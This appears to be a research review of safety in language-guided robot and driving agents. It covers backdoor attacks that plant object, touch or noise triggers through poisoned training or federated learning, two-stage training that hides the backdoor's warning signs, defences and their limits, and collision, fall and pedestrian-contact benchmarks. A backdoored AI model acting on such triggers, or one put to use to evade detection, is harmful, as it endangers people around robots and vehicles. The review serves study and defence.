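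The everyday-object backdoor belongs in the second row. He and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the data and the training objectives, then uploads the model to a public site. When they used the usual reward for good navigation in the last stage of training, the agent stopped at the yoga ball in only 73% of tests. They restored the rate to 100% by changing the reward, which an attacker who only contributes data can't do.

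Downloading even one component of a robot's system can put its builder at risk. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe TrojanRobot, an attack on robot arms that places the backdoor in a vision-language model, one module of a larger system.

### Early attacks on planners and driving models

Two studies from 2024 showed that backdoors could affect the decisions of language models that control vehicles and robots. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 as planners for simulated driving and household tasks. The attacks made the planners accelerate towards an obstacle or tell a household robot to put a knife on a bed.

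One study compared three kinds of trigger. The first is a rare phrase in the planner's prompt, which the attacker has to insert while the system is running. The second is a situation, such as a grey bin at the roadside, which requires no access to the running system. The third is a phrase in a database the planner consults, so it enters the prompt when the planner looks up a similar situation. The phrase triggers succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, and the situation triggers in 65–90%. Unlike a run-time prompt injection, a trigger phrase doesn't have to contain an order, because the model has already learned what to do when the phrase appears.

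Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used objects that might appear on a road, such as a football or a balloon, as backdoor triggers. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, made LLaVA-1.5 recommend sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon. The paper gives both 0.3% and 1.1% as the rate at which this backdoor misfired on ordinary road images. The model gave its driving decisions as text, and no car carried them out.

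The backdoored driving models also did well on general tests of answering questions about images. On one test, VQAv2, they scored 79.55 to 79.68, compared with 79.83 for the clean model, so a company that chose its model by that score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Why an object is harder to learn than a word

A trigger phrase always consists of the same words, but an object used as a trigger changes in appearance with the viewpoint, and its colours change with the lighting. A knife on a worktop looks like a long blade with a handle from above and a small bright spot from the end. If it is behind a bowl, only the handle may show. A model that learns the trigger from too few views may miss the knife from a new angle or mistake a spoon for it.

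BEAT used two simulators to measure both mistakes in household agents that move about, pick things up and put them down. In OmniGibson, seeing a knife made the agent abandon its task, pick up the knife and place it on the sofa. In EB-ALFRED, seeing a vase made the agent pick it up and drop it. The successful attacks took nine steps on average, so the agent had to pursue the new goal through a series of decisions.

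Zhan and colleagues first trained each model on a mixture of normal and malicious examples. They then added a stage that taught the model to distinguish scenes with the trigger object from matching scenes without it. In the table, a false activation is a trip on which the agent began to reason as if it had seen the trigger object when none was present. All figures are percentages.

| Model and simulator | False activations, first stage only | False activations, both stages | Attack success, first stage only | Attack success, both stages |
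|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, OmniGibson | 7.0 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, EB-ALFRED | 22.5 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| InternVL3, OmniGibson | 50.0 | 0.0 | 46.5 | 74.1 |
| InternVL3, EB-ALFRED | 81.3 | 0.0 | 69.0 | 80.8 |

A careful tester would probably have noticed something wrong after the first stage alone. InternVL3 reacted to a vase that wasn't there on four out of five trips, and it succeeded in 16% of ordinary tasks, compared with 24% for a version trained without the backdoor. The second stage made the attack more reliable and removed these warning signs. The model no longer misfired, and it succeeded in 26% of ordinary tasks.

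The training scenes had knives only in expected places, but the backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time when the researchers put knives in bathrooms, gardens and garages. Many of the failures in EB-ALFRED came from small or partly hidden vases. In OmniGibson, some agents switched to the attacker's goal but then failed to reach or grasp the knife.

These agents were poor at their ordinary tasks, with success rates of 18–34% after both stages. In OmniGibson, Qwen2-VL carried out the attacker's task in 77.9% of triggered tests but the owner's tasks in only 18% of ordinary tests. The attacker's task was always the same, which makes it easier to learn. The paper reports 100 scenarios for each triggered test, but attack percentages such as 77.9% don't fit that number. The researchers may have left out trips on which the agent never saw the object.

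Zhan and colleagues also planted a backdoor in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without a copy of the model's parameters. The service didn't support the second stage. The attack succeeded in 32.4% of OmniGibson tests and 55.8% of EB-ALFRED tests. The backdoored model completed 14% of ordinary EB-ALFRED tasks, compared with 36% for GPT-4o after harmless fine-tuning.

The paper tested no defences, but its measure of false activations suggests one. The agents wrote out their reasoning, and a backdoored agent would mention a "knife law" that its owner had never given it. A program that checks the planner's reasoning for references to paper notes could also check for such laws, although an attacker who knew about the program could train the model to give an innocent reason instead.

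### A trigger underfoot

An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data has less control than one who trains the model. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) study this weaker attacker using a simulated four-legged robot. The trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes that the robot senses through its feet. The robot's planner, based on Qwen3-VL, receives a map, a list of objects seen and a summary of foot pressure. When the backdoor activates, the planner picks a waypoint near a blue cylinder that stands in for a person.

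Foot pressure is a noisy signal, and sudden starts and scrapes along a wall also produce unusual readings. The backdoored planner therefore has to distinguish the patch from an ordinary stumble. The test included 240 separate planning decisions.

| Situation | Decisions | Chose the waypoint near the "person" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 80 | 1 |
| Other unusual pressure | 80 | 6 |
| Crossing the patch | 80 | 61 |

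The paper suggests that the backdoor's 76% activation rate (61 out of 80) understates the danger because a robot makes several decisions while crossing the patch. With three independent decisions, the backdoor would activate at least once on about 99% of crossings. False activations accumulate in the same way. If the planner errs once in 80 normal decisions, it has about a 47% chance of at least one error on a trip with 50 decisions. One error is too few for a precise estimate, but an owner might notice this backdoor sooner than one would expect from the 98.75% score for normal walking.

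The described dataset contains 124 decisions made on the patch, and the researchers used all of them in training. They say the 80 test decisions were separate but don't explain where those came from. If any of the test decisions also appeared in training, the 76% rate is too high. The researchers also saw the robot turn towards the cylinder in some complete simulated runs, but didn't report a success rate for them.

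Defenders need to check more than the camera images and instructions. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a robot arm's starting position as the trigger and reports attack success above 90% across five models.

### A dishonest household

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to some of the participating households. Each household trains the model on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them into a new model. The server never receives the households' data.

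Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?* with 61 simulated houses, five of which belonged to the attacker. Each training round used 12 houses, so on average about one was the attacker's. The attacker altered its own examples so that the agent learned to move towards any view containing a certain pattern of random noise, whatever the instruction said. The other houses had no examples with the pattern, so training on them probably did little to undo this behaviour.

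The table gives percentages for houses the agents had not seen in training. "Followed trigger" counts only the steps where the pattern was in view, and gives the share in which the agent moved towards it.

| Dataset and agent | Success, no attack | Success, attack | Followed trigger, no attack | Followed trigger, attack | Followed trigger, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 46.5 | 46.5 | 5 | 68 | 64 |
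| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 53.4 | 52.2 | 5 | 85 | 76 |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 33.5 | 33.2 | 8 | 66 | 41 |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 39.4 | 38.4 | 9 | 73 | 49 |

The success rates come from trips without the pattern and changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The other percentages are for single steps rather than whole trips. To lead CLIP-ViL along five viewpoints on R2R, an attacker would need it to follow the pattern five times in a row. If the steps were independent, that would happen about 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

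The attacker also has to add the noise to the agent's images during the trip. The researchers acknowledge that a real object would be harder to use because it looks different from each viewpoint. BEAT later addressed this difficulty.

### Comparing how participants link words and images

A server can't reliably identify malicious households by looking for unusual changes to the model, because an honest household with dark rooms and unusual furniture also produces them. Two existing defences, Bulyan and FLTrust, made the attack more successful, probably because they discarded honest households and so gave the malicious ones more influence. CLIP-ViL followed the trigger on 85% of steps without a defence, 94% with Bulyan and 97% with FLTrust.

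Zhang, Di and colleagues instead compare how each household's model links language to vision. An honest household trains its model to connect "walk along the corridor" with a view of a corridor, whatever the corridor looks like. A malicious household trains its model to ignore the words whenever the noise appears, which disrupts that connection.

To detect the disruption, the server adds two short lists of adjustable numbers at the point where the model matches words with views. Every household starts a round with the same values, and training changes them. The server then compares only the direction of each change, up or down. For two households, the similarity is

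S = (number of matching directions − number of opposite directions) / total

If 75 out of 100 numbers moved in the same direction, S is (75 − 25)/100 = 0.5. The server keeps the households that are most similar to the others and ignores the rest for that round.

The defence didn't reduce success on ordinary trips. It worked much better on RxR than on R2R, where CLIP-ViL still followed the trigger at 76% of the steps. If the steps were independent, the defence would cut the chance of following the trigger five steps in a row from about 21% to 3% on RxR, but only from 44% to 25% on R2R.

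The server has to estimate the number of malicious houses in advance, which a real server wouldn't know. In the experiment, it assumed one per round, which was the correct average. But if it draws 12 houses at random from 61, five of them malicious, about a quarter of the rounds will include two or more malicious houses. With ten or more malicious houses among the 61, the attack succeeded almost every time against all the defences, including this one.

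An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to evade it by having malicious households return the adjustable numbers unchanged. This raised the share of R2R steps on which CLIP-ViL followed the trigger from 76% to 80%.

### What a defender has to know

The most direct test for a backdoor is to show the agent the trigger, but the tester doesn't know what the trigger is. If it is one of 10,000 kinds of household object, trying 500 of them gives a 5% chance of finding it. The chance is lower if the trigger is one particular door, or something the agent detects by touch rather than sight.

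Some defences work without that information but need something else.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the colours and brightness of images | Nothing about the trigger | HAMT still stopped at the yoga ball every time |
| Compare household updates with a trusted model (FLTrust) | A clean dataset on the server | CLIP-ViL followed the trigger on 97% of R2R steps |
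| Compare how households link words and images | The expected number of malicious households | The rate fell from 85% to 76% on R2R and from 73% to 49% on RxR |
| Train the model further on clean data | Clean examples and the ability to retrain | Strong against BadVLMDriver, weak against a newer backdoor |

A defender can use further training against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Ni and colleagues retrained a backdoored driving model on up to 3,000 clean examples, and the largest set reduced attack success to nearly zero. However, they point out that this takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model, which defeats the purpose of using a model someone else has fine-tuned.

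More recent research on robot arms shows that clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) plants one in a general vision-language-action model before users adapt the model to their own tasks, targeting the parts of the network that this adaptation changes least. After users' clean training, the attack succeeded in 95.3% of trials in one simulator and 79.8% of trials on real tasks. An older attack, *BadVLA* (2025), which had reached up to 100% in its own tests, succeeded in 31.7% and 36.6% of trials under the same conditions.

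Nobody has reported the same comparison for a navigation agent, so a builder who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean routes can't assume that this has removed a backdoor, even if the agent then completes every test route.

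## Collisions, wrong paths and stalls

Standard tests score where a trip ends, so an agent can pass even if it repeatedly bumps into furniture on the way to the right room. A perfect record on test routes therefore doesn't show that an agent travels safely, even if no one has tampered with it. Nor does it rule out a backdoor.

According to Wang, Hu and Mu, an attacked agent may misidentify barriers, take incorrect paths or crash into objects. A misidentified barrier is an error inside the agent that harms nobody until the robot acts on it. The table lists outcomes that a person in the building could observe, with one way each can happen.

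| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The robot touches an object or a person | A depth sensor measures through a glass door, the map shows clear floor, and the robot drives into the glass |
| Detour | The robot reaches its goal by a needlessly long route | A patch hides a television from most angles, so the robot searches other rooms before it finds it |
| Wrong destination | The robot stops somewhere else | A language model imagines a bookcase, takes the next door on the left and stops in the bathroom |
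| Stall | The robot stops making progress | Glare on a polished floor puts false obstacles on the map, and the planner finds no free route |
| Fall | The robot tips over or collapses | A walking robot's camera misses a low step, and a foot catches on it |
| Harmful task completed | The robot carries out an order that does harm | A jailbreak gets a dangerous order past the planner, and the sensors, map and motors then work correctly |

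The success rate counts a run as a success if the robot stops in the right place, even if it took a detour or the task was harmful. A harmful task also gets the maximum SPL if the robot took the shortest path there.

### One hidden table, several outcomes

The same cause can lead to different outcomes. Suppose dim light hides a low table from a robot until it is 1 m away. The distance the robot needs to stop is

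distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is how quickly it can slow down. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs about 0.38 m, so it stops well short of the table. At 1.5 m/s it needs about 1.88 m, and it hits the table at roughly 1.3 m/s.

In a wide corridor, the slower robot can go round the table and lose only a few seconds. If the table blocks the corridor, the robot stalls. A legged robot that tries to step over the table may fall.

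A bumper switch that cuts the motors limits a collision to one contact, after which the robot stalls. A movement filter can stop the robot before it touches anything, but only if a sensor has detected the obstacle. Stopping isn't always safe, because a robot that stalls in a fire exit could trap people.

### Contact on successful trips

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, October 2026) measured how often agents touch things when nobody attacks them or disturbs their images. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs six published agents without retraining them. It uses all 1,839 R2R-CE episodes in buildings that the agents hadn't seen in training, and 1,223 episodes from RxR-CE.

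The simulator, Habitat, treats the robot as a cylinder and stores a navigation mesh, a map of the floor where that cylinder fits. Habitat doesn't model solid bodies colliding. If a forward step would take the robot off the mesh, the simulator shortens the step, and VLN-SAFE records a contact. Turning on the spot never counts as a contact.

The table gives R2R-CE results in percent. The first three columns of figures use the simulator's usual setting (sliding), and the last uses a stricter one (blocking).

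| Agent | Success | Successes that included contact | Successful and free of contact | Success with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 56.8 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 50.5 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 38.5 | 34.4 | 27.7 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 40.9 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 41.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 |

Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact. On the longer routes of RxR-CE, the figure was 78–79% for the two agents tested.

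Successful ETP-R1 episodes that included contact had five contact steps on average. Across the six agents, the first contact typically came 32–46% of the way through the episode.

A total collision count would not have shown this clearly, because it mostly reflects failed trips. Successful episodes contained only 1.2–42.1% of each agent's contact steps, since failing agents often push against the same obstacle many times.

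### Sliding and blocking

When a forward step would take the robot off the mesh, the simulator moves it along the edge of the obstacle if sliding is on, and leaves it where it is if the setting is blocking. With sliding, a robot that meets a wall at an angle of 30 degrees and tries to move forward 25 cm still travels about 22 cm along the wall (25 cm × cos 30°).

A blocked robot's next image is almost the same as its last, so the agent is likely to order the same step again. In runs with blocking, ETP-R1 tried 28,428 times to move forward from a position and heading where an earlier step had failed, and every attempt failed again.

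Blocking lowered success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, mainly because agents got stuck. The share of episodes in which an agent tried to go forward at least five times in a row without moving rose from 4–6% to 43–71%. StreamVLN used up its 500 actions in 52.9% of episodes, and ETP-R1 used up its 15 planning decisions in 38.4%.

When the researchers repeated the successful trips with blocking, 44–91% of those that had included contact failed, depending on the agent. But 11–42% of the contact-free trips also failed, which is odd because the simulator would have had nothing to block in them. Some agents probably make different choices when they repeat a trip, in which case avoiding contact is partly luck.

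He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, made the same comparison and got similar results. StreamVLN's success rate fell from 57.1% to 30.3% in their test and from 56.0% to 27.7% in VLN-SAFE. DualVLN's fell from 65.3% to 51.5%, and JanusVLN's from 58.0% to 24.8%.

Blocking is a simplification too, because a real robot may glance off a wall and carry on, or its wheels may slip.

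The choice of setting makes published success rates hard to compare. Pham, Luong and Le found only three papers with standard results that stated their setting. A 15-point difference between two agents could come entirely from the simulator.

The measured contact rate also depends on how contact is defined. Some researchers count a collision only when a forward command leaves the robot almost motionless. With sliding, that method missed 78–88% of the episodes with contact. For ETP-R1, it would detect contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%.

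### What success rate and SPL leave out

It is reasonable to expect a high success rate and SPL to indicate safety, because an agent that understands a room well should avoid the furniture, and one that rarely gets lost has less time to hit things. When obstacles block the agent's movement, collisions also lower the success rate directly.

The VLN-SAFE results don't support this view for the usual setting. OmniNav had the highest success rate, at 67.5%, but 56.8% of its successes included contact. It therefore succeeded without contact in about 29% of all its episodes (0.675 × (1 − 0.568)). Three agents with lower overall success rates succeeded without contact more often.

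Newer agents succeed more often, but they have not become better at avoiding contact when they succeed. Seq2Seq, which dates from 2020, succeeded in 22.1% of episodes, while the much newer ETP-R1 succeeded in 64.6%. The share of successes with contact was almost the same, at 41.5% for Seq2Seq and 41.7% for ETP-R1.

SPL can favour the less careful robot. If the shortest route is 10 m and follows a wall closely, a robot that scrapes along the wall scores 1, while one that leaves more room and travels 10.5 m scores about 0.95.

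Results from ETP-R1 show that SPL depends little on contact. In episodes with sliding, adding an obstacle-avoidance program raised contact-free successes from 37.7% to 50.1%, but SPL barely changed, going from 55.5% to 55.2%.

The success rate with blocking is more useful, but it doesn't measure safety. ETP-R1 succeeded in 50.5% of episodes with blocking, and 42.3% of those successes still included contact. Pham, Luong and Le recommend that papers state the simulator setting and report the share of successes with contact, the number of contact steps and the number of separate collisions.

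### A guard for forward steps

The collision guard that helped ETP-R1 sits between the agent and the simulator and can reject forward steps. Before designing it, Pham, Luong and Le looked for signals that could predict a collision within the next three actions.

Each signal's score is how often it ranked a risky moment above a safe one, and guessing scores 0.5. Depth readings scored 0.76–0.83 on R2R-CE, and a record of earlier failed steps scored 0.86–0.98. Measures of the agents' own confidence scored 0.30–0.67, and the useful measures differed between agents. A builder therefore can't assume that an agent's confidence will drop before a collision.

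The guard uses the two better signals. If a forward step moves the robot less than 1 cm, the guard records the position and heading and rejects later attempts to repeat that step. It also uses the current depth images to estimate the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle after each proposed step, and rejects any step that would leave less than 5 cm.

After a rejection, the guard looks for a clear direction in 15-degree increments, up to 90 degrees to either side. It turns the robot by the smallest angle that gives a clear path, moves it one step and returns control to the agent. If no direction is clear, it turns the robot towards the most open space without moving it forward.

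The guard allows some suspicious steps because rejecting them all could leave the robot stuck. After three depth-based rejections in a row, it stops rejecting steps based on depth until the agent proposes one that looks clear. After 12 depth-based rejections in an episode, it stops for the rest of the episode. Allowing these steps carries some risk of contact.

The table shows the results on R2R-CE with blocking, in percent.

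| Agent | Success, no guard | Success, guard | Contact-free success, no guard | Contact-free success, guard | Reduction in contact steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 39.2 | 83 |
| ETPNav | 41.5 | 52.2 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 86 |
| OmniNav | 31.4 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 27.0 | 62 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7 | 50.1 | 22.8 | 29.7 | 97 |
| CMA | 12.1 | 24.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 98 |

Every agent succeeded more often and completed more trips without contact. With sliding, the guard barely changed success rates but raised contact-free success by 4.1 to 12.4 points for the four agents tested.

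The guard reduces contact steps mainly by stopping a robot from pushing against the same wall again and again, so it is less protective than the large reductions suggest. With the guard, OmniNav's separate collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.3 per episode, because long pushes were split into short contacts and OmniNav's trips lasted longer.

The share of successes that included contact also rose for three of the five agents, from about 18% to 41% for StreamVLN. Because of the guard, many trips that would have ended against an obstacle succeeded instead, and these count as successes with contact.

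Tests on ETP-R1 with parts of the guard removed explain this. The memory of failed steps alone raised success to 57.6%, about as high as with the full guard, but left contact-free success at 29.1%. The depth check alone raised success only to 52.9% but raised contact-free success to 39.2%. The memory can't prevent the first contact in a new place, so that depends on the depth sensor.

Better sensing would help considerably. When the researchers gave the guard the simulator's map of free floor, contact-free success rose to 61.3%. A simpler change, rejecting steps that would leave less than 10 cm of space, raised it to 47.0% and also improved overall success. The researchers fixed the 5 cm limit before the tests, so a builder could probably do better by adjusting it.

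The guard has not run on a physical robot. It needs accurate measurements of the robot's movement and depth images from all around, which the benchmark supplied from a ring of 12 simulated cameras. Many household robots have only a forward camera. Glare or a glass door would also give the guard bad depth readings, and its give-way rule could then let the robot drive into an obstacle that it had correctly detected.

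VLN-SAFE's contact data don't include force, speed or damage, so a gentle touch on a sofa counts the same as a blow to a glass cabinet. The test also has no moving people.

He and colleagues instead retrained part of DualVLN. Their method, VeSTA, generates several short paths, tries them in a simulator with blocking and trains the agent to prefer those that make progress without contact. A second network chooses among the candidate paths during a trip. On R2R, contact fell from 34.0% of steps to 12.7%, and success rose from 51.5% to 53.6%. The trained agent needs only a colour camera.

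They also tested VeSTA on a four-legged robot, in a hallway, in a bedroom and on trips between rooms. With VeSTA, the robot reached its goal without contact in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 33 of 60 for the original DualVLN. Chance could explain the difference. Even with VeSTA, the robot managed only 9 of the 20 trips between rooms, though no people were in its way.

### Falls and the robot's body

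Habitat represents the robot as a cylinder that can't fall over, so legged robots need a different simulator. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLN-PE, which simulates the physics of humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots. The navigation agent still chooses where to go, but a separate learned controller has to move the robot's legs and keep it upright.

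The researchers left out routes with stairs because the controllers couldn't handle them reliably, so the falls in their results happened on routes that should have been fairly easy. The table gives results for the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, in unfamiliar buildings. The last column is calculated from the fall rate and the distance, assuming no episode had more than one fall.

| Agent | Success (%) | Falls (%) | Stuck (%) | Average distance | Falls per 100 m |
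|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 22.4 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 7.1 m | 1.2 |
| CMA, original training | 16.0 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 6.6 m | 2.3 |
| CMA, further training in VLN-PE | 23.3 | 18.6 | 4.8 | 8.6 m | 2.2 |
| VLMaps, 200 episodes | 20.0 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 m | 1.5 |

Comparing fall rates requires accounting for distance, because a robot that walks further has more chances to fall. VLMaps had the highest fall rate per episode, but it fell less often per metre than either version of CMA. Further training made CMA fall in more episodes, but its fall rate per metre hardly changed.

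An agent that barely moves can also look safe. In a scanned laboratory, NaVid kept turning on the spot and travelled only 1.4 m on average. It succeeded in only 5.8% of episodes, but it fell in just 4.7% and its stuck rate was zero. The stuck rate did not count this turning, which a person waiting for the robot would call a stall.

Training a navigation agent on images recorded by a walking robot can reduce falls. A walking robot's camera sways with each step, so images from smooth movement prepare the agent poorly. When Wang, Xia and colleagues trained CMA from scratch on images from smooth, idealised movement, a humanoid robot fell in 25.7% of episodes. Training on images from the walking humanoid reduced falls to 18.6% of episodes and raised the success rate from 13.5% to 18.8%.

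The body also affects what the agent sees. With its original training, CMA succeeded in 16.0% of episodes on the humanoid and 11.0% on the wheeled robot, but only 4.7% on the four-legged one. The researchers attribute the last result mainly to the robot's low camera, about half a metre above the floor. Adding training data from all three bodies raised success to 26.9%, 20.0% and 23.8% respectively. These success rates don't measure falls, so they don't show which body is safest.

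In *HumanoidVLN*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) compared falls across four humanoid robots on the same 933 routes. The table shows the results for the NaVILA model.

| Robot | Success (%) | Episodes with a fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-A | 31.7 | 2.7 |
| Unitree G1 | 28.2 | 7.9 |
| Internal-B | 26.8 | 7.0 |
| Unitree H1 | 22.0 | 71.0 |

The model's success rate was only about six points lower on the H1 than on the G1, but the H1 fell nine times as often, so success rate alone would have been a poor indicator of the increase in falls.

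The H1's height may not be the cause, because each robot also has its own walking controller. In VLN-PE, the same type of robot fell in 8.6% of episodes with NaVid. The models and routes differ, but such a large gap suggests that the H1's controller in HumanoidVLN was much less stable. Anyone who puts an existing navigation model on a new robot needs to test the two together.

### People who move

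Hitting a person is more serious than hitting furniture, and people are harder to avoid because they move. *DPed-VLN* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated homes with up to six people, running each episode once with everyone standing still and once with people walking about.

The table gives percentages for 921 episodes. The researchers trained one version of their own agent, DPet, by imitation and another by trial and error.

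| Agent | Success, people still | Success, people moving | Contact with a person, people still | Contact with a person, people moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 23.0 | 21.6 | 2.1 | 40.2 |
| StreamVLN | 15.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 | 37.2 |
| DPet, imitation | 35.8 | 22.7 | 1.5 | 28.2 |
| DPet, trial and error | 39.4 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 42.5 |

When people moved, NaVILA touched someone in 40.2% of episodes, up from 2.1%, but its success rate fell by only 1.4 points. The agent with the highest success rate also had the most contact with people. These results are the clearest evidence that success rate is a poor measure of safety in an occupied building.

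An average over time can also hide these contacts, because a collision takes only a moment. NaVILA stayed at least half a metre from everyone for 90% of its steps, but a robot with that record could still hit someone during the other 10%.

Warning about pedestrians in the instructions didn't make NaVILA safer. Its contact rate was 43.3% with the warnings and 40.2% without them. Further training on 3,000 examples with people in them reduced StreamVLN's contact rate from 37.2% to 27.1%, but reduced NaVILA's only from 40.2% to 39.5%.

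Penalizing collisions in training does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them either. The trial-and-error version of DPet lost reward for hitting people or coming too close. With the pedestrian warnings, it touched someone in 36.7% of episodes, compared with 30.3% for a version trained without the penalty. The difference may be chance variation between training runs, but the results don't show that the penalty worked.

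How often a simulator checks for collisions can change an agent's results. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark with simulated people, tested different step lengths while checking for collisions only at the end of each step. Lengthening the steps from 25 cm to 1 m reduced the BEVBert agent's total collision score from 4.71 to 0.63 and raised its success rate from 21% to 26%. But success fell close to zero when the simulator checked every 25 cm along the longer steps, so the apparent improvement came from collisions it had missed mid-step.

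Dong and colleagues also ran a four-legged robot in an office, a living room, a hallway and a lobby, each with two to four volunteers walking freely. They report that it coped with moderately busy spaces but struggled in tight corridors and when people suddenly came together. This description suggests where problems arise, but not how often the robot would touch someone.

### Crashes on public roads

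Public records contain more about self-driving cars than about household robots, because regulators and safety boards investigate serious road crashes. These cars sense, decide and move in the same cycle as household robots, though they don't follow spoken directions through a house.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It reclassified her several times, and each time discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

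The safeguards also failed, because Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor. Within the navigation system, the fault lay in the model, since the sensors had detected the pedestrian in time.

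In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m as it tried to pull over. In its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. This accident also involved a fault in the model. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, but here a stall would have been better.

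In December 2023, two Waymo driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other, causing only minor damage. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo said in its recall filing that the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Both taxis made the same mistake because they ran the same software, and a fleet of household robots that share a model could fail in the same way.

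### Deliberate attacks outside research

None of these three crashes involved an attack, and researchers carried out all the patch, light and injection attacks described in earlier sections. In the closest real-world case, protesters in San Francisco stalled driverless taxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was much simpler than the researchers' attacks because it needed no computed pattern, forged instruction or access to the model.

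The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack. Research papers and a few well-known crash investigations cannot replace a systematic search of police files, court cases, insurance claims and manufacturers' logs. Companies also have little reason to disclose attacks they have detected and dealt with.

Investigators could also easily miss an attack. To recognise an adversarial patch, they would need the camera images from before the crash and a reason to examine an odd-looking sticker. If a robot vacuum cleaner goes to the wrong room because of a pattern on a cupboard, its owner will probably carry it back without looking for the cause.
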